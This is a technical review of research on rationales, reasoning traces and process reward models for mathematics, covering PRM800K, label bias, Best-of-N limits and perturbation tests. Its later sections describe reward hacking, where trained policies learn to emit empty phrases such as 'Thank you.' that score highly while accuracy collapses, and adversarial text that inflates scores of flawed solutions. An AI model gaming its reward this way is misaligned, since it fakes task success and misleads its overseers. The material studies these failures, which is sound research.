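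This method still requires someone to write an explanation for every new question. When the team trained and tested the classifier with ECQA-style explanations written by a T5 model, its accuracy was about 45 percent, lower than it would have been with no explanations.

### Reasons written by a larger model

Human explanations are expensive, so developers now often use a large model to write them for training a smaller one. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for 18 tasks, using GPT-3.5 to write the reasons and keeping only those that led to the correct answer. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 to write reasons before its answer, so here the reasons could affect the answer.

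Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets, and it also rose on two sets of school science questions. But on 11 of the 18 tasks, the model did worse than one trained on answers alone. It scored 9.2 points lower on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Harder tasks tended to show larger gains, which fits the idea that written steps help with problems that take steps to solve.

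In a control experiment on three datasets, Zhu and colleagues replaced the reasons with meaningless placeholders of the same length. The losses disappeared, so they must have come from what the reasons said rather than from the extra length or the format.

They also examined 100 cases in which the model trained on reasons was wrong and the one trained on answers was right. The reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely restated the problem in 23. For a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, the model's reasoning focused on the company's decisions, and it classified the item as business when the correct label was science and technology. The answer contradicted the reasoning before it in only two cases. In the others, the bad reasoning might have led to the wrong answer, or the model might have settled on the answer early and written reasoning to fit.

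The training explanations had no obvious flaws. GPT-4o checked 360 of the explanations GPT-3.5 wrote and rated all but one as helpful, and the team thought the exception was helpful too. Explanations that look good to a reader, or at least to another language model, can evidently still make a model less accurate. The study did not test whether human-written explanations would have the same effect on a model of this size.

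### Training on wrong, shuffled and swapped reasoning

Reasoning models write a long sequence of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Several groups have repeated the shuffled-explanation test on these traces by damaging the reasoning in the training data while leaving the final answers correct. If a model learns from the meaning of the steps, it should perform worse after training on the damaged traces.

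Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a capable model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 mathematical reasoning traces written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 66.3 percent. (The paper's table gives the first average as 56.7, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.) The average still reached 63.1 percent when the model was trained on traces that ended in wrong answers, and 62.0 percent when it was trained on correct traces with 70 percent of their digits replaced by random ones.

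The order of the steps mattered more. When Li and colleagues shuffled all the steps of each trace, accuracy was 56.1 percent, even though every trace still ended with an intact worked solution. When they deleted the steps and kept only that solution, accuracy was 49.5 percent, lower than with no training. The researchers concluded that models learn the structure of reasoning, such as when to check a result or go back, and that the content of individual steps has little effect.

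This claim is too strong. Accuracy fell to 2.7 percent when every digit was randomised. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain mostly valid steps, so including it damages the training data only mildly. The benchmarks are also small. Most of the difference between the models trained on correct and wrong-answer traces comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and the two models were three problems apart on it. The model could already solve 85 percent of the problems in one benchmark before this training, so the traces may have taught it when to use mathematics it already knew.

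In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training data included traces that recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's own trace was valid. In a damaged version of the data, each maze was paired with a different maze's trace. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet they solved slightly more mazes like those in training than models trained on correct traces did, and far more mazes of some unfamiliar kinds. On one set of cave-like mazes, a model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4 percent, while its counterpart trained on correct traces solved 62.1 percent.

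Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found that the meaning of a trace can matter, whereas the previous result alone would suggest that it is irrelevant. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations. A typical problem asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, given the number of manatees in the marsh and the number of organs in each manatee. Models trained on swapped traces did worse than models trained without traces, and on longer problems they did little better than always answering zero, which is right about 15 percent of the time.

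| Test | Writer of the traces | No traces | Correct traces | Damaged traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks (Li and colleagues) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 54.2% (before training) | 66.3% | 56.1% (all steps shuffled) |
| Familiar mazes (Valmeekam and colleagues) | A* program | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% (swapped) |
| Arithmetic, up to 15 operations (Puduppully and colleagues) | Problem generator | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% (swapped) |
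| Arithmetic, 20 operations (Puduppully and colleagues) | Problem generator | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% (swapped) |

Puduppully and colleagues tested milder damage in the arithmetic task by scrambling the first tenth of the sentences in each trace into an unreadable block. Models trained on these traces wrote similar blocks, so none of their traces was valid, but they were as accurate as models trained on clean traces, even on problems longer than any in training. The block still contained the names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact. Evidently, a model can use information in a trace even when it is written in a form no reader could follow.

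Nobody has established why swapped traces help with mazes and hurt with arithmetic. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because swapping only some of the maze traces was worse than swapping all of them. In the arithmetic task, each result depends on earlier ones, and a trace about a different problem gives the model no place to compute those earlier results.

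People wrote none of these traces, so the experiments provide limited evidence about human reasons. A program records every step in a fixed format, whereas an annotator writes a sentence or two and leaves out whatever seems obvious. The maze and arithmetic models had also never been trained on ordinary language, so they had no prior understanding to apply to an explanation, although the maze team got broadly similar results with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) extends the comparison to question answering in English. It reports that training on traces a program had built to be correct gave the lowest accuracy of the options tested, and that traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the highest for all but one model.

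Correct training traces do not guarantee correct reasoning either. In the arithmetic study, the model trained only on valid traces gave invalid traces for 0.5 percent of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6 percent on problems with 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a reader could find the errors only by checking the trace against the problem. In the salt marsh example, a step could add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still get the right total, because both numbers are 21.

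Training that rewards only correct outcomes can widen this gap. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further, rewarding only correct paths. A model that had learned from correct traces of cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2 percent of mazes to 89.1 percent, but the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. A model trained on a more regular type of maze showed no such decline, and about 98 percent of its solutions still had valid traces.

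Even a valid trace can mislead readers about what a model has learned. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on the arithmetic problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, the share of its own traces without unnecessary steps dropped from 99.9 to 40.2 percent at 15 operations. They also changed which quantity some problems asked for, leaving the rest of the text the same. The model trained on traces without unnecessary steps then included such steps more often, and around nine in ten of them led towards the answer to the original question.

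## Human step labels in PRM800K

Rewarding a model only for correct outcomes can produce right answers with invalid steps, as happened with the cave-like mazes. In process supervision, people judge each step of a solution, and a reward model learns from their judgments. Two studies of mathematical problem-solving established the method.

### The two founding studies

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected step labels for model solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect.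 Of 91 candidates, 21 qualified as annotators. Their marks gave labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

The team trained a process reward model (PRM) to predict, after each step, whether the solution was correct so far. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer will be right and needs no human step labels. Each reward model scored 96 sampled solutions per problem, and each system's final answer was the one with the highest total score. Annotators then looked for faulty steps in 200 of each system's solutions that had correct final answers.

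| How the model learned to write solutions | How the team chose its answer | Human step labels? | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | No | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | No | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | No | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | No | 14.8% | 4.4% |
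| Imitating human-written solutions | PRM | Yes | 14.1% | 3.5% |

One solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to find how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculates six masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies by two to get 12.

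Human step labels made less difference than one might expect. The gap between 4.4 and 3.5 percent is about two solutions in 200, and the raters often disagreed about such solutions (Cohen's kappa was 0.34). The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps less reliably lead to bad outcomes.

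Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. In the main phase, they mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest PRM, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They stopped labelling a solution at the first step they marked negative.

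The PRM's score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score drops to 0.08. A single bad step can therefore give a solution a low score if the PRM assigns that step a low probability.

The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It did better than an outcome reward model or majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9 percent, the outcome reward model 63.8 and majority voting 61.3.

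The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also trained small models on identical ones. Step labels again gave better results, but these labels came from the large PRM instead of people. The result is good evidence for feedback on steps but only indirect evidence for human feedback. All of these scores are also based on final answers, so a solution like the one about the face masks would count as a success.

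Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise find the first error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5 percent had a faulty step on GSM8K and 18.8 percent on MATH. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain mostly olympiad-level problems, the shares were 32.2 and 51.8 percent. The team discarded about 30 percent of solutions because the experts could not agree, so these figures leave out many of the hardest cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

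### A verdict without a reason

Under PRM800K's instructions, steps can get the same label for different reasons. A neutral step must be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. A negative label can therefore mean that the step contains an arithmetic error, doesn't belong at that point, or includes a calculation that is too hard to check.

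Recording more than a verdict on each step is difficult. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step, which would have given some idea of what was wrong. They found the task hard to specify. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had taken a different but valid approach, and agreement between annotators was hard to measure. Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error (mathematical, logical, conceptual and missing justification) but did not ask their experts to classify the errors they found, because they considered this intractable.

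The model has to infer the reason for a label. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a mistake that their PRM failed to catch. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up with the same contents. The solution says that there are five colours and so "five ways they can exchange the same color of ball", and gets a probability of 1/6. But by the time Bob picks, he has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

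Suppose a labeller marks that step negative and the PRM trains on the label. The real reason is that the step forgets one of Bob's balls, but the PRM could also fit the label by giving low scores to any step that states a count without listing the cases, or to any short step late in a probability problem. More labels would rule out some of these cues. To learn which ones the PRM still uses, researchers have to alter the problems or wording and see how its scores change.

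Researchers have not settled what it means to label a step correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and it proposes one under which a solution reaches the right answer if and only if all its steps are correct. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it would count "there are 2 days in a day" as a correct step in a solution that reaches the right answer of 12 masks. Among Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer, more than half contain a step that experts called wrong but this definition would call correct.

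Stopping at the first negative step also leaves out what happens afterwards. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that modern reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it. Their reward model estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that it breaks a valid line of reasoning, and β, that it repairs a broken one. If g is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is:

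g′ = g(1 − α) + (1 − g)β

If g is 0.10 after an apparent mistake, and the next step has α = 0.05 and β = 0.80, then g′ is about 0.82. Because the steps are linked, a label on the final outcome can also help train the estimates for earlier steps. The team used only a fifth of PRM800K, along with many outcome labels, and reports an average improvement of 5.6 percent over a leading PRM when the models guided a search for solutions. PRM800K has few examples of repair, so the model must learn β largely from outcomes.

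### Why plausible wrong steps get high scores

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that labellers marked 73.1 percent of the steps in PRM800K as correct, although only 14.2 percent of its solutions are correct as a whole. A solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth is wrong, but it adds nine positive labels and one negative one. The imbalance also depends on which solutions were chosen for labelling. In the first phase, before OpenAI began to select convincing wrong answers, 85.1 percent of solutions were correct but only 58.6 percent of steps.

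A higher share of correct steps in the training data raises the score a PRM gives to steps that look plausible. Suppose 90 percent of correct steps and 50 percent of wrong steps look plausible, and the PRM can detect nothing else. If half of its training steps were correct, it would give a plausible step a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. With 73.1 percent correct, the score would be (0.731 × 0.9)/(0.731 × 0.9 + 0.269 × 0.5), or 0.83. Wrong steps that look plausible would get the same score as correct ones that do.

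The team's main example is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level judgments, it recognised 95.36 percent of correct steps but only 30.66 percent of wrong ones. This shows that a strong PRM can have a bias toward accepting steps, but it doesn't show what effect the imbalance in PRM800K has, because the model learned from automatic labels rather than PRM800K's human labels.

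The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the model on pairs made up of a correct and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution. The loss is −log σ(r(correct) − r(wrong)), the same form as the loss for preferences between whole answers. Each pair contains one correct and one wrong step, which removes the imbalance between them. A feature that raises both scores equally, such as a fluent style that both steps share, does not reduce the loss.

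PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The team made more by using later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations, since those steps came too early. They also dropped the pairs that were hardest for the model and trained on the rest in order of difficulty. All the models in this table start from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Further training | Human step labels? | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
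|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Matched pairs from PRM800K | Yes | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Single steps, with the extra data | Yes, for part of the data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM: matched pairs, extra data, ordered by difficulty | Yes, for part of the data | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Acceptance fell by 22 points, and the human-labelled pairs account for about eight of them. Most of the rest of the fall came after the team added the extra pairs, in which the "wrong" step may be true but premature. A model can learn from these pairs that a final result should not appear before the working, which is useful but not the same as learning why a calculation is mistaken. The team also dropped the hardest pairs, including every pair in which the model preferred the wrong step, and those are the clearest cases of the bias they set out to fix.

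PRISM offered a better trade-off between the two kinds of error on PRMBench, so it was not simply stricter. On ProcessBench, its F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. When PRISM supplied the rewards for training a small policy, accuracy rose from 31.2 to 42.5 percent on GSM8K but fell from 5.0 to 4.0 percent on olympiad problems.

### The ceiling on Best-of-N

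A reward model that accepts wrong solutions limits Best-of-N, no matter how many solutions are sampled. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and a the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. Suppose the reward model outputs only yes or no and accepts every correct solution, and the system picks at random from the accepted solutions.

A sampled solution is correct and accepted with probability p. It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. With enough samples, there will almost certainly be at least one accepted solution, so the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches:

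p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If p = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46. Halving a to 0.25 raises the ceiling to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.175), or 0.63. More sampling can't raise it, because new samples contain correct and wrong solutions in the same proportions.

Here a refers to whole solutions, not steps, so PRISM's 69.3 and 47.1 percent should not go into the formula. The PRM has one chance to reject a solution for each wrong step in it. PRMs also give graded scores, and with many samples the outcome depends on which solutions score highest, so the real limit could be higher or lower.

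Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions only slows the search. That is true only if the model accepts no incorrect solutions. If it accepts a share a of incorrect solutions and rejects a share b of correct ones, the ceiling on accuracy becomes p(1 − b)/(p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a), where p is the share of all solutions that are correct. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.25, raising b from 0 to 0.2 lowers the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.58. The extra correct steps that PRISM rejects may therefore lower the ceiling as well as slow the search.

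### Human and automatic labels compared

Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate step labels automatically. The usual method, which Math-Shepherd made popular, has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the completions reach the right answer. These labels can misjudge whether a step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step.

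Zheng and colleagues compared how well PRMs find the first error in a solution. The F1 score in the table combines the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first error with the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error.

| PRM | Human step labels? | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Yes | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
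| Skywork-PRM-7B | Not stated | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | No | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | No | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |

The model with human labels has the highest average and does best on hard problems, but the PRMs are built on different language models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, averaged 87.9 when the team simply asked it to find the first error. Being able to solve the problems and think before judging evidently helped more than PRM800K's labels did.

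Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the same group at Alibaba, made a fairer comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench and Best-of-8. In Best-of-8, the PRM chooses among eight solutions and only the final answer counts.

| Source of step labels | Human step labels? | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
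|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | No | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (the team's data) | No | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (the team's data) | No | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| PRM800K | Yes | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, despite having the least training data, and it kept its advantage on problems harder than any in PRM800K. But it located the first error in only 29.8 percent of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Part of its advantage may also come from the solutions in PRM800K rather than the human labels, because only the judge and the team's own completions were used to label the same solutions.

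On Best-of-8, the differences were small, and a majority vote beat all four PRMs with 66.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that Best-of-8 rewards a PRM for accepting bad reasoning, because a PRM that rejects a solution for a faulty step loses a point if the solution's final answer is right. They also found that many existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that those models had shifted towards judging answers rather than steps.

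The team then kept only the examples in which the judge and the completions agreed on where the error was. This left about 40 percent of them, and a PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team used this filter for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages about 73 on ProcessBench, according to the PRISM study. Automatic labels can therefore produce a PRM that finds errors better than one trained on PRM800K, at least with careful filtering. But the same model accepted most of the wrong steps in PRMBench, so a PRM's apparent quality depends heavily on the test.

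Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, isolated the effect of the human labels more directly. They trained two PRMs from the same language model on the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, and the other from the probabilities that the language model itself gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. On Best-of-8, the PRM trained with human labels scored 60.0 percent and the other scored 60.1. All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so the test barely distinguishes between them.

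The two PRMs differed more when they were used to reward a policy during training. One seven-billion-parameter mathematics model learned to exploit the human-labelled PRM's scores when they were its only source of reward, and training collapsed within 50 iterations. With the other PRM, training ran to the end with no sign of this. A general model of the same size eventually exploited both. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but the human labels evidently did not stop a policy from finding steps that scored well for the wrong reasons.

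## Altering problems and solutions to see what step scorers respond to

A policy that exploits a PRM has found features other than sound reasoning that the PRM scores highly. Researchers can look for these features directly by changing only one part of the input and measuring how much the score changes.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, use a problem in which Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back five times a week. The solution begins by adding 3 and 3 to get 6 miles a day. Putting that step in other words should leave the score alone. Moving Jeff's work to 8 miles away, without touching the solution, makes the solution wrong, so the score should drop. If R is the score for a whole solution, the quantity to watch is:

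ΔR = R(altered) − R(original)

A sound judge would give a ΔR near zero for the rewording and a strongly negative one for the new distance. The right response to some other edits is less clear. For example, without the question, a judge can check that 3 + 3 = 6 in Jeff's solution but can't tell whether 3 was the right number.

### Deleting or replacing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a small mathematics model write 32 solutions to each question in four datasets. They scored the solutions with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, then altered the input and scored them again. Deleting the question changed the scores little. Substituting a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting the solution down to its final answer also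 changed the scores a lot.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on their internal consistency rather than on whether they follow from the question. I doubt the results show that.

 

A solution usually repeats the facts it uses, so a human marker could also do much of the marking without seeing the question. Changing the numbers, by contrast, makes a correct solution wrong, so a sound judge's scores would also change a lot. The team measured only the size of each score change, not its direction, so the results don't show whether the scores moved the right way.

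The effect on Best-of-N is easier to interpret. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics datasets. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions generated by a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Two reward models from the RLHFlow project, one that scores outcomes and one that scores steps, chose among eight solutions generated by a much weaker general model.

| What the reward model read | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Skywork PRM, 7B | RLHFlow outcome model | RLHFlow PRM |
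|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the solution missing | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the solution missing | 64.6% | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

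(For the larger Skywork model, the paper gives the last two averages as 64.5 and 64.7, but the scores beside them average 65.5 and 64.5.)

Without the question, the smaller Skywork model lost 0.4 of the 2.1 points that selection had added, and the RLHFlow outcome model lost 3.0 of 10.4. They kept about 81 and 71 percent of their benefit, respectively. Keeping this much is easier in Best-of-N than it sounds, because all the candidates answer the same question and a model can often rank them by errors in the working. It needs the question mainly to detect solutions that misread it.

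The last row is the best evidence that these models use the question, because a wrong question would not mislead a model that ignored it. When given the wrong question, both RLHFlow models chose slightly worse than no selection, and the larger Skywork model lost nearly all its benefit.

### Eight kinds of edit

Tiwari and colleagues used a wider set of edits to test the larger Skywork PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that accepted most of the wrong steps in PRMBench. GPT-4o made the edits, starting from solutions in ProcessBench, and checked that each harmless edit preserved the mathematics and each harmful one contained the intended fault. The researchers then inspected by hand the cases where a score moved by more than 0.5.

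Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the team used its score after the last step. Qwen's PRM checks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The table gives the mean ΔR, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | No | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | No | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
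| Fewer words | No | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | No | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Different question | Yes | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | Yes | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | Yes, according to the team | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

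The harmless edits barely changed either PRM's scores, while the harmful ones had uneven effects. Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers no longer matched, but by only 0.32 when the whole question was about something else. This is odd because the second mismatch is much more obvious to a person.

The paper contradicts itself about mismatched questions. Its text says that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises them, with changes clustering around −0.8, while Qwen's largely does not. But in the table, Qwen's score falls further. A cluster at −0.8 is also hard to reconcile with Skywork's mean of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25. Similarly, one caption describes Qwen's PRM as missing the added assumptions, but the table shows its score dropping by 0.78 on average. The Best-of-N results above suggest that the larger Skywork model does respond to a wrong question, but they can't show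 which of the two PRMs responds more. Resolving this would require recomputing the figures from the team's released data.

Skywork's small response to added assumptions may not be a failure either. The paper's example adds a sentence to a solution about remainders, assuming that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20, and the calculation then continues unchanged. If the final answer is still right, a model that predicts success need not lower its score much, though one meant to detect faulty steps should.

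Studies differ on how step scorers should respond to extra words. Tiwari's team treated added wording within a step as harmless. *PRMBench* (2025), which has 83,456 step labels, tests whether PRMs detect redundant steps, which could be removed without affecting the solution's correctness. Some of the "wrong" steps that Qwen's PRM accepted on PRMBench may therefore have been true but unnecessary.

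### Training a policy on the scores

Training a policy to maximize a PRM's scores can reveal cues that no edit was designed to test. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter general model on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, using the smaller Skywork PRM's score as the only reward. The score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked between 3 and 4 percent.

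To find out what the policy had learned, the team gave it problems from AIME 2025 and had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. If better reasoning had raised the score, rewording should have made little difference. The mean score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 once the trained policy's solutions had new wording. The calculation is then:

gain from training = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

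loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share of the gain lost = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43 percent

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43 percent of the gain to style and the remaining 57 percent to content. However, the share that the policy did not deserve could be much higher than 43 percent. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so there is little sign that the mathematics improved, and rewording would leave some undeserved features in place, such as an elaborate sequence of steps.

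The figure could also overstate the effect of style, because rewording might lower scores for other reasons. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions too would help test this, but the paper reports no such comparison. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02, so these other reasons probably don't explain much of the 0.169 drop, but that test did not include the smaller model.

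The low accuracy is weaker evidence about the PRM than it seems. This policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so even a perfect judge would have found very few correct solutions to reward. The large rise in the PRM's score despite this is more informative.

With Qwen's PRM as the reward, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error for a PRM that only detects errors to penalize. In a sense the PRM scored the step correctly, but the absence of errors was the wrong measure of how well the policy had solved the problem.

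### Do these models detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but their own edits are the best evidence against this. When they changed the numbers in a question and left the solution as it was, Qwen's score dropped by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. A model that measured only the solution's fluency would have given the same score both times.

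The harmless edits do little to show whether step scorers respond to fluency or to reasoning. A paraphrase by GPT-4o is presumably about as fluent as the original, so a fluency detector and a careful checker of reasoning would both give it about the same score as the original. Telling them apart would require correct solutions in clumsy English and wrong ones in polished English, but none of the eight edits made sound mathematics read badly.

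The team also searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The smaller Skywork model was very vulnerable to this, the larger one only slightly, and Qwen's not at all. Qwen's PRM did fail badly in training, but the exploit was an opening sentence that made no claims, so it is odd to call it an exploit of fluency.

The 43 percent figure comes from one small PRM and one small policy, so it doesn't support a general claim about PRMs. It is good evidence that this PRM rewards style when a policy is trained to find high-scoring styles. It is also compatible with the finding that Skywork's larger model doesn't respond to ordinary rewording, because training can produce wording far from anything in an ordinary solution.

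Elsewhere in the paper, the team offers a narrower explanation that fits the results better: PRMs detect local features, such as whether a step is correct, and miss global ones, such as whether the solution is making progress. Qwen's PRM caught mismatched numbers and most added assumptions but gave full marks to a response that never started on the problem.

### What carries over to human labels

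None of the PRMs in these two studies is known to have learned from human step labels. Qwen's and RLHFlow's PRMs learned from automatic labels, and RLHFlow followed Math-Shepherd's method. Skywork names the language models it built its PRMs on but doesn't say where its step labels came from. The results therefore can't show that a model failed to learn reasons people had recorded.

Solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step provide some evidence about human-labelled PRMs. They work like naturally occurring altered inputs, since the final answer gives no hint of the error. Zhang and colleagues took 521 such solutions from ProcessBench. Across the four datasets combined, a PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 33 percent of them, while a PRM built on the same language model but trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels did so in under 4 percent. The figure was 17 percent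 for Skywork's 7B model and 56 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Human labels evidently trained the PRM to respond to more than the final answer, though it still missed two-thirds of the errors.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then used its scores as the only reward for training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3 percent at the best checkpoint, slightly above the 48.3 percent they got by rewarding correct answers. The AIME experiment produced no comparable gains, but this policy was stronger and its training problems were easier.

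The gains depended on how Cheng and colleagues combined the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose a solution opens with three harmless remarks that score 0.9 each, followed by two faulty calculations that score −0.8 each. The sum from the first remark is 2.7 − 1.6 = 1.1, so training makes such remarks more common even though the solution is wrong. The team replaced the sum with the lowest score from that step onwards. Each remark then gets −0.8, and training makes all three less likely. With sums, training collapsed at training step 25, as the model learned to talk about the problem without solving it.

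Taking the minimum delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. At step 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the team saw the same pattern in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's design. It scores each step based only on what comes before it, so the score can't depend on whether a solution follows.

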